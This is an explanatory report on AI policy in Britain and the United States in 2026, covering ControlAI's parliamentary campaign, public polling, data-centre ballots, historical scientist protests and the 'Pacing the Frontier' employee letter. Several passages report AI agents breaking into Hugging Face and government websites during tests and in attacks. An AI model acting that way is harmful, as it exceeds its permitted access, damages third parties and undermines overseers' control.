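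Officials described a two-stage plan to Politico. Britain would first seek technical standards, with companies largely able to monitor their own compliance. It would then seek a formal agreement, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. The G20 cannot impose rules on its members. President Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

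Burnham told the committee that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, but the leaders are due to adopt the compact that month. Andrew Strait, who led work on societal resilience at the AI Security Institute until August, expects full standards to take years. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs Parliament's cross-party group on AI, thinks the four principles still need a lot of work.

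Britain could apply some of them at home without waiting for the G20. Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, suggested to ITPro that the government make transparency a condition of operating in Britain. Such a rule would cost Google much less than a ban on training, so it would give Google little reason to move DeepMind.

### How ControlAI recruited members of Parliament

ControlAI, a non-profit whose backers include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, runs the clearest organised campaign on frontier AI in Britain. In late 2024, with no existing connections, it began contacting MPs and members of the unelected House of Lords. Its staff briefed them one at a time on the risk of human extinction from superintelligence, then asked them to sign a public statement.

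*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives the fullest account of the results. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. They report 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About three staff members did most of the work, and nearly half of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. Of the signatories, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster, divided almost equally between the two houses. The signatories therefore included about 46 MPs, or 7 per cent of the House of Commons.

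The text they signed is fairly moderate. It notes that leading scientists and AI executives want the risk of extinction treated as a global priority, and it distinguishes useful specialised AI from superintelligence, which would "compromise national and global security". Its only demand is that the government keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems, which a Labour member could support by agreeing with the party's manifesto.

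ControlAI later asked for more, helping to draft an amendment to the cyber security bill that Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed in March 2026. The amendment would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government has since rejected the idea of such a "kill switch". The House of Lords also held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk.

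On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". It defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage British security because it can get round or disable the human authorities. Regulators could not easily apply that definition to a system that did not yet exist, so the bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to building one (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation*, 2026). Those restrictions are the part of the bill most likely to affect DeepMind, depending on how broadly ministers defined a precursor.

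Three days later, more than 70 members of Parliament and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill and to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the next debate for 13 November. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government help, and Burnham's principles at the end of that month did not include a ban.

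Recruiting politicians is easier than changing a government's policy. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings on AI with the industry and about one with ControlAI, according to lgonza's figures. At the technology ministry alone, Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings, more than all non-industry groups combined. These meetings do not prove that Google changed policy, since ministers have ordinary reasons to meet a large employer, but they gave it far more opportunities to argue its case.

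ControlAI has not built a mass movement. Its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, which won perhaps five to ten signatures. About 200,000 people wrote to their representatives during the campaign for a climate law that Friends of the Earth began in 2005. The campaign won the support of 412 members of the House of Commons, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Large movements can also fail. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament brought tens of thousands of people onto the streets from 1958, but Britain kept its nuclear weapons.

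### Campaign, incidents or diplomacy

The timing suggests that the campaign was not the main cause of Burnham's change. ControlAI had more than 100 parliamentary supporters by December 2025, but the government did not change its policy for more than seven months after that. When it did, it refused the law that ControlAI wanted. The September letter also included a request that Burnham use the G20 presidency, which he is doing, but Liz Kendall, the former technology secretary, says the government was already discussing AI as a G20 priority before he took office. The campaign may still have made it easier for him to give his warnings, because dozens of politicians from all the main parties had already endorsed stronger ones.

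The incidents of 2026 fit the timing much better. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and reports followed that AI agents had attacked government websites in Australia, the United States and Canada. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In late November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, to take services offline. Burnham told the committee that the attackers had used AI tools, although investigators had not established who they were. One of Politico's sources says this attack convinced him that the matter had become serious.

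Burnham's allies describe a more gradual process, in which reports of rapid progress accumulated and Carney, French President Emmanuel Macron, intelligence officials and King Charles all pressed the subject on him. Campaigners used the same events. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's head, Miotti, called the outcry after Coxon's resignation "a prime opportunity" to start work on an international ban. The campaign and the incidents are therefore hard to separate completely, but the incidents would have reached the prime minister without ControlAI.

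Neither explains why Burnham chose an international pact over a British law. An attack on a benefits ministry is, if anything, an argument for domestic rules. The wish for a leading diplomatic role explains the choice better, and it predates his government. Sunak hosted the first summit in Britain. In April 2026, Kendall wanted to use the institute's expertise to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Burnham also has a model in Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 during the financial crisis and built part of his reputation on the response.

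A pact also spares Burnham the hardest decision, which is whether to legislate before any other country has agreed to do the same. A British law would put at some risk DeepMind's presence in London and the AI Security Institute's early access to American models. With a pact, he can call for human control of frontier AI while Britain keeps both.

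## Public opinion on the pace of AI and what governments did with it

Public opinion on AI matters more in the United States than anywhere else, because American limits would apply to most leading developers. The country also has the chips, money and researchers to build frontier AI, so holding back would count as restraint. Most Americans now think AI is developing too fast. The federal government has refused to slow it down, and public opinion has so far had its clearest effect on where companies can build data centres.

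### What Americans say about the pace

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. Of these, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said "too fast", compared with 54 per cent of Republicans.

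About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About as many gave the same importance to protecting workers, but only about half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China. Republicans cared more than Democrats about competition, but the two groups largely agreed on human control.

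Americans who want AI to develop more slowly do not necessarily want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits, found in 2025 that 64 per cent wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. The same person can support a pause when asked about one and still choose slowing when a poll offers that too.

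In a 2023 survey reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 48.9 per cent of Americans called the pace of AI development too fast, but 71.0 per cent agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". So at least 22 per cent of respondents supported slowing AI development without having called its pace too fast. The form of the question probably explains part of the difference, because people tend to agree with statements that an interviewer puts to them.

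The same survey let people answer "not sure", and 18.6 per cent did. Excluding them raises the 2023 share saying "too fast" to 60 per cent, close to the 64 per cent of September 2026. Much of the apparent growth in concern may therefore come from differences in the answer options. An Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026 put the figure at 71 per cent, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Different pollsters use different panels and questions, so the lower September figure doesn't show that concern fell over the summer.

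Repeated surveys by one pollster are better evidence of a trend. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, most sharply among young adults.

### Opinion in Britain, Germany, India and China

The best recent comparison between countries comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. They first asked how far people agreed "that AI requires regulation". Support was strong in all seven countries, highest in China, Britain and the United States and lowest in India and South Africa.

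Almost anyone can agree with that statement because it mentions no drawback. The researchers therefore also ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The features were combined at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

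Safety had by far the largest effect on which proposals respondents chose. They picked safety-first proposals about 56 per cent of the time and innovation-first ones about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government authority and for international rules were only about a quarter as strong. The preference for safety is real but moderate, and much weaker than the 80 per cent majorities that some polls report.

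The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small in China to rule out chance. The British, Germans and Indians favoured international over national rules, but the Chinese preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Any agreement of the kind that Britain's Andy Burnham or the Nordic leaders want would need the support of China and the United States, whose citizens were the least enthusiastic about international rules.

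The experiment covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, but not the training of more powerful models. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) adds Finland, France, Italy, Spain and Taiwan, with 1,000 respondents in each of nine countries, but concentrates on military AI. Less is therefore known about European and Asian opinion on the pace of frontier development than about American opinion.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that highly educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than everyone else. Most politicians and senior officials belong to that group, which may be one reason governments are keener on rapid development than their voters are.

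### When a rival carries on

Opponents of a slowdown argue that China would continue anyway. Gallup tested a version of this argument in spring 2025 by asking 3,128 American adults about AI-enabled weapons. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39 per cent supported developing them and 48 per cent opposed it. Support rose to 53 per cent if another country was developing such weapons.

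America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned polling group, found an equally large shift in views on AI in general. After participants considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, the share who wanted AI "as quickly as possible" rose 14 points to 33 per cent, though half still preferred limits.

In both surveys, mentioning a rival changed the balance by 14 points, enough to produce a majority for AI weapons but not for rapid AI development. The second result may overstate the effect, because the pollsters asked the same people twice, and they could guess which answer the new information favoured. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by giving the argument to only some respondents and comparing them with the rest. The research centre GovAI ran one on arguments about a US–China arms race. Its *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* concludes that anyone warning of the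 dangers must also explain the trade-offs between policies.

Other polls include the trade-off with China in the question. In a December 2025 Fox News survey, eight in ten registered voters preferred careful AI development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China, according to Balara (2025) in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In April 2026, a majority of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed by Change Research wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, also cites a 2025 survey in which most voters wanted America to keep its lead and slow China down. Voters would like both caution and a lead over China, and they face no consequences for giving up that lead in a survey.

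People who fear China may still support limits on AI. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, found that some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China unrestricted, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. A president who wanted to negotiate such an agreement could expect some support from voters who would reject a limit on American companies alone.

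### High concern, low priority

Some people answer polls on AI without having much of an opinion. In an American experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people about a nonexistent "Public Affairs Act", and about a third offered a view. Few people know what a training run is, so questions about pausing one may produce similar guesses. Arguments can also change views on AI policy fairly easily. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that telling some of its 2,142 American participants about AI's environmental benefits lowered their support for regulation.

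In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who knew more about AI supported regulation more strongly, so ignorance does not explain the demand for rules.

Low salience is a bigger obstacle to campaigners. Salience is how much weight voters give an issue relative to others, and polls around the November 2026 elections gave conflicting impressions of AI's salience. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concludes that AI was on many voters' minds but did not define the election. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) disagrees. The table combines figures from both with others from Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) and Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

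| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue in the vote for Congress | Under 1% chose AI and data centres |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres |
| Gallup, around the election | Ranking of 11 issues | AI and data centres came 10th |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove the vote | 1% chose AI, the lowest of all the options |
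| NBC News exit poll | How much data centres mattered to the vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |

In the first four questions, respondents had to weigh AI against the cost of living, corruption and other issues. In the exit poll, voters could name data centres as a major factor alongside several other issues. The first four questions are a better guide to whether a politician will lose an election over AI. A president who ignores the 64 per cent who think AI is moving too fast risks little if nearly all of them vote on prices.

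Neither party has an advantage on AI that would encourage it to make the issue central. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more than the Republicans to handle it. Another 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

A crisis could quickly make AI more important to voters. In a discussion published by The Argument, one participant compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it. Lundgren and Tallberg point to nuclear power, where dramatic events have changed public views of regulation. The AI hacking incidents of summer 2026 did not have such an effect, and voters still ranked AI near the bottom among issues that autumn.

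### Washington's refusal and the voluntary accord

Trump opposes slowing AI because he thinks China would gain an advantage. His administration still considered testing models before release, according to a White House economic adviser in spring 2026. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned weeks later that a system modelled on drug approval could cause the US to lose the race to China. The argument about China is especially effective in Washington. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the China specialist Samm Sacks describes an open secret there: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

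On 29 September 2026, the day after the AP-NORC interviews ended, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. The same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

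The accord may improve how companies manage risk, but it does not call for smaller models or slower development. It also leaves enforcement to the companies, which most voters dislike. In a poll for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 65 per cent preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models and 22 per cent preferred voluntary review. The institute campaigns for such rules, which may have influenced its choice of questions.

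Public concern may still have influenced the accord. A president facing elections in five weeks had reason to want to look responsible, and so did executives. But the heads of several laboratories had also been asking for a slower pace that month, and nobody has shown that polls changed the outcome.

### What state laws require

State legislators have gone further than Congress, where efforts to pass federal rules have stalled. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on frontier models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who warn of serious dangers.

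A year earlier Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have been a real limit on frontier AI. The law that replaced the bill requires companies to describe their precautions but gives the state no say over what they build.

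New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards, according to WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Illinois has passed laws that bar AI systems from providing therapy and forbid employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers. The Illinois laws may protect patients and workers, but they don't limit which models developers can train.

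Cato's analysts complain that a California or New York law can become national regulation in practice, a domestic version of the Brussels effect that gives large states leverage. Supporters of light regulation have therefore tried to block state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have held back such laws for years. Voters seem to agree with that decision, since only 16 per cent in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

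### Votes against data centres

Opposition to data centres has restricted the industry more directly than concern about AI's pace has. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reports that in April 2026, 66 per cent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a rule that would require a public vote on large tax districts of the kind that can subsidise data centres. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres. Governing reports that the developer of a proposed site there had already withdrawn in March.

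On 3 November, opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. Other reports give slightly different totals. More than half of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules.

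Most opposition to data centres is about the effects of the buildings themselves. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28 per cent mentioned environmental damage, 15 per cent noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. A quiet data centre that had its own power supply and used little water would address many of these objections and could still train a frontier model.

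Concern about AI itself plays some part in opposition to data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a local ban on data centres fell by a third, from 57 to 38 per cent, when respondents could choose AI standards instead.

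| Measure | What it restricts | Effect on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing by law | None required |
| California and New York laws | Secrecy about safety plans and incidents | No cap on training |
| Illinois laws | AI in therapy and employment | None |
| Local data-centre votes | Construction in particular places | Indirect, if companies cannot build elsewhere |

The local bans only partly pass the test of restraint. Unlike the Swiss in 1962, these voters imposed a restriction, and companies will not build some projects where they had planned to. But developers can move to another county, state or country. Cato notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. The bans also apply equally to sites that train the most capable models and sites that store photographs. They would slow frontier AI only if enough places adopted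 them to create a shortage of computing power, and even then companies would probably prioritise their most valuable training runs.

### The November midterms

The Democrats won both houses of Congress. Two rival groups with money from the AI industry had tried to influence the result. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which Anthropic supports, wants stricter rules. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates won, while Public First spent more than $63 million and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These win rates are weak evidence of public opinion, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats.

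Its best-known success came in June, when it helped to defeat Alex Bores, a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. It spent $8 million against him, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The industry then became more cautious. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, an analysis by The Intercept in HR NEWS (2026), reports that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. It attributes the retreat to the public's hostility to data centres and AI. If that is right, public opinion restrained the industry's lobbying but not the technology itself.

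It is less clear that AI won votes for the Democrats. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after the researchers allowed for party and ideology. But Trump was the best-known defender of data centres, so some voters may have turned against data centres because they already disliked him. Reason also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because many Republicans also opposed data centres by then.

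Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in the House of Representatives. Most of the plans that Democrats announced after the election concern jobs, chatbots, transparency and the power of technology companies (NDTV Profit; Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further and called for a national ban on data centres. An AI bill will generally need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto it.

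Texas may act sooner. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he said it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. He lost the election to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who said his pause was one "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction. Texas is one of the main sites of the American building boom, so a statewide moratorium would affect frontier developers much more than a vote in a single town. Days after the election, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad. That could make a Texas moratorium more effective, because developers shut out of the state would have fewer places to go.

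## Scientists and laboratory employees as campaigners

Voters can block a data centre, but they have little say over what a company trains there. The people who design frontier models are better placed to influence this, because they know the risks at first hand and their employers depend on them. Scientists and laboratory staff can use this position to lend their authority to a warning, refuse to do the work, or reveal what only insiders know.

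Warnings from scientists work only if they reach people with the power to act on them. Refusing to do the work can succeed even against a hostile government, but it fails if the employer can hire someone else or buy the product abroad. One person can disclose information alone, but may lose their career for it.

### The Göttingen declaration

In 1954 West Germany promised its allies that it would not make nuclear weapons on its territory. The promise did not rule out acquiring weapons made elsewhere, and by 1956 Germans were arguing over plans to equip their new army with tactical nuclear weapons. The University of Göttingen's *The “Göttingen Manifesto”* describes how nuclear physicists first tried to dissuade the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, in private. They concluded that this had failed when Chancellor Konrad Adenauer publicly played down tactical weapons on 5 April 1957, likening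 them to artillery.

A week later, eighteen leading nuclear scientists took their case to the newspapers, without revealing any secrets. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker wrote most of the text, and the four Nobel laureates who signed included Otto Hahn, a discoverer of nuclear fission, and Werner Heisenberg. In the *Göttingen Declaration* (1957), they corrected the chancellor by explaining that a tactical atomic bomb is as destructive as a normal atomic bomb. They argued that a small country could best protect itself by renouncing nuclear weapons "explicitly and voluntarily". None of them would help to make, test or use such weapons, they said, though they would go on working on peaceful atomic energy.

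According to Lorenz's *Protest der Physiker* (2011), the declaration dominated the front pages the next day and stayed in the news for over a week, and most of the comment was approving. Some of the same scientists had signed a similar appeal in 1955 that attracted hardly any notice, so famous names alone do not explain the response. In his English summary, *Protest of the physicists* (2011), Lorenz also cites the coming election and the chance to present the dispute as a personal conflict with Adenauer.

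The government's policy barely changed. Adenauer met his critics and agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons for a few months, when he had no decision to make on them. He soon pressed West Germany's claim to such weapons in Washington, and in September 1957 his party and its Bavarian ally won 50.2 per cent of the vote. In March 1958 parliament voted to equip the army with "the most modern weapons", which opened the way to nuclear arms. Secret talks with France and Italy about jointly building a bomb continued until Charles de Gaulle ended them that year.

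By 1963 the German army had launchers for American nuclear warheads, which it could fire only with American consent. Lorenz concludes that West Germany never got its own bomb because its allies would not allow it, and that the scientists influenced the government for a few months at most. Sachse (2016), in *Die Max-Planck-Gesellschaft und die Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs (1955–1984)*, also gives more weight to the allies' reservations than to the scientists' objection. The Deutsche Physikalische Gesellschaft's *Physik und Verantwortung* (2007) argues instead that the debate contributed substantially to the government's retreat. But the physicists' society was marking the anniversary of a protest its own members organised, and its account is hard to reconcile with the vote of March 1958.

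The eighteen scientists' refusal to work on a bomb was never tested. American warheads needed no German designers, so the eighteen could not stop their army from acquiring launchers by withholding their work. Their refusal might have mattered more if the joint project with France and Italy had gone ahead.

The declaration had a clearer effect on public debate. The Social Democrats and the Free Democrats both opposed nuclear arms for the army in their 1957 election programmes, and a national protest movement, "Fight Atomic Death", followed in 1958. Max Born, another Nobel laureate among the eighteen, signed the movement's appeal, but Hahn refused because he thought it too close to the Social Democrats. The Swedish group AMSA was similarly wary of political labels and kept communists out of prominent positions.

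### The AI letters of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the first widely noticed AI letter, which called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no leading laboratory stopped.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though it did not commit them to any specific action.

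In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton and Bengio. The heads of those three laboratories did not, although they had been willing to describe an extreme danger from the work the ban would cover.

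### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* is an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies. It appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures a few days later.

The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* reports that staff from Microsoft and the French developer Mistral also signed. None of the employers named in these reports is Chinese, which matters because the letter is about international coordination.

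The signatories write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them. Society may need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They give no examples, but a technical tool could let outsiders check how many chips a company is using for a training run, and a governance tool could be an agreed rule on when everyone must slow down.

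The letter's signatories do not ask any company to slow down now, propose a cap on training, name a level of capability that should trigger a slowdown, or promise to do anything themselves. Some news coverage made the letter sound stronger than it was. CNN's report, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), began by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don’t want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

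The narrow request helps explain why so many people signed. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the wording for separating preparation from action, so that people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to slow down. Some signatories wanted more than the letter requested. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

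OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter's aim. OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement on the need for such tools, "including the ability to slow it". Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond.

A senior employee's signature can do little to commit a company, as Meta's case shows. Its chief scientist signed in July, but by mid-September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had joined Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang in raising concerns with President Donald Trump about a plan for an industry-funded regulator. They stalled the plan, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*.

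### Resignations, disclosures and evidence to Congress

Some insiders leave so that they can speak out. Hinton has briefed Congress on AI since he left Google. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike moved to Anthropic. He signed *Pacing the Frontier* two years later. Jacob Coxon also gave a public warning when he left Anthropic in September 2026.

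An employee who resigns can draw attention to a warning but may still be unable to reveal the evidence for it. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Six signed anonymously, according to The Hill. All thirteen asked for protection from retaliation and an end to agreements that ban criticism over risks, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave employees some protection, though nobody has shown that the letter led to the law.

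The best-known disclosure of 2026 came from Hugging Face rather than from a whistleblower. The company itself detected the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents and reported it to the police before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. Employees could have made more difference in the RubyGems case, which OpenAI failed to report to the European Commission.

Scientists have also tried to influence legislators directly. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders invited his colleagues to a briefing by experts, according to Mediafax's *Liderii din domeniul tehnologiei solicită reglementarea inteligenței artificiale*. A research paper that month examined a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate. On 23 September Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place. He had been planning the bill for some time,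 so the warnings may have strengthened his arguments without changing his proposal.

### What companies and governments gave as reasons

Several of the most important steps came before the July letter. If the letter changed what companies did, we would expect them to have made their decisions after it and to have mentioned it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause | AI might soon build its successors without meaningful oversight |
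| June | Anthropic suspended its newest models under US export controls | What the models could do |
| July | OpenAI paused training | The Hugging Face breach |
| 28 July | Employees published *Pacing the Frontier* | The prospect of automated AI research |
| 28 September | OpenAI delayed a new model | Safety concerns from its researchers |

Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Several outside experts thought the incident might also have met the threshold for a pause under OpenAI's own safety policy, but OpenAI did not confirm this. OpenAI disclosed the breach a week before the letter appeared, which probably helped the letter attract signatures and attention.

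Anthropic's pause also followed break-ins by its models, which the company disclosed in late July. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These measures responded to the kind of accident that had just happened, whereas the letter was mainly about automated research.

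The September delay is better evidence of employee influence. OpenAI attributed it to concerns that its researchers had voiced, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The researchers had raised these concerns internally about a particular model, and management could act without waiting for a competitor or a government. Altman said the next day that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". The decision was still OpenAI's, and the company could reverse it.

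The White House was divided over AI before the letter. In May Trump dropped a planned order that would have subjected models to an extended government review, after his adviser David Sacks intervened. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who feared that AI-led cyberattacks could damage the banking system, helped persuade Trump to sign a weaker version. The government had also held back the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials were responding to what the models could do, without prompting from the letter.

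Trump has not taken up the letter's request. In late September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but would not control the pace of development. Trump then said he had not wanted to do anything with China, "because we’re leading". The White House accord he signed with AI companies that month was voluntary. In October he set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The task force could recommend the tools the signatories want, but asking for a report commits the government to very little.

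Some officials objected to a unilateral slowdown, which the employees had not proposed. In MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, calls slowing down "unilateral disarmament". The signatories had asked for an international effort because they also thought no country would slow down alone.

Laboratory staff had more visible influence in Norway than in Britain, because warnings from inside the industry prompted the Nordic call. In Britain, Andy Burnham relied on his government's AI Security Institute, and ControlAI had already lobbied Parliament. Neither country's leader has proposed a limit on training.

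### Why the signatories keep building

The most common complaint about these letters is that the people who sign them keep developing AI. Musk signed the call for a pause in 2023 and launched xAI the same year. Anthropic's leaders say that AI may soon improve beyond human control, but they continue to develop it.

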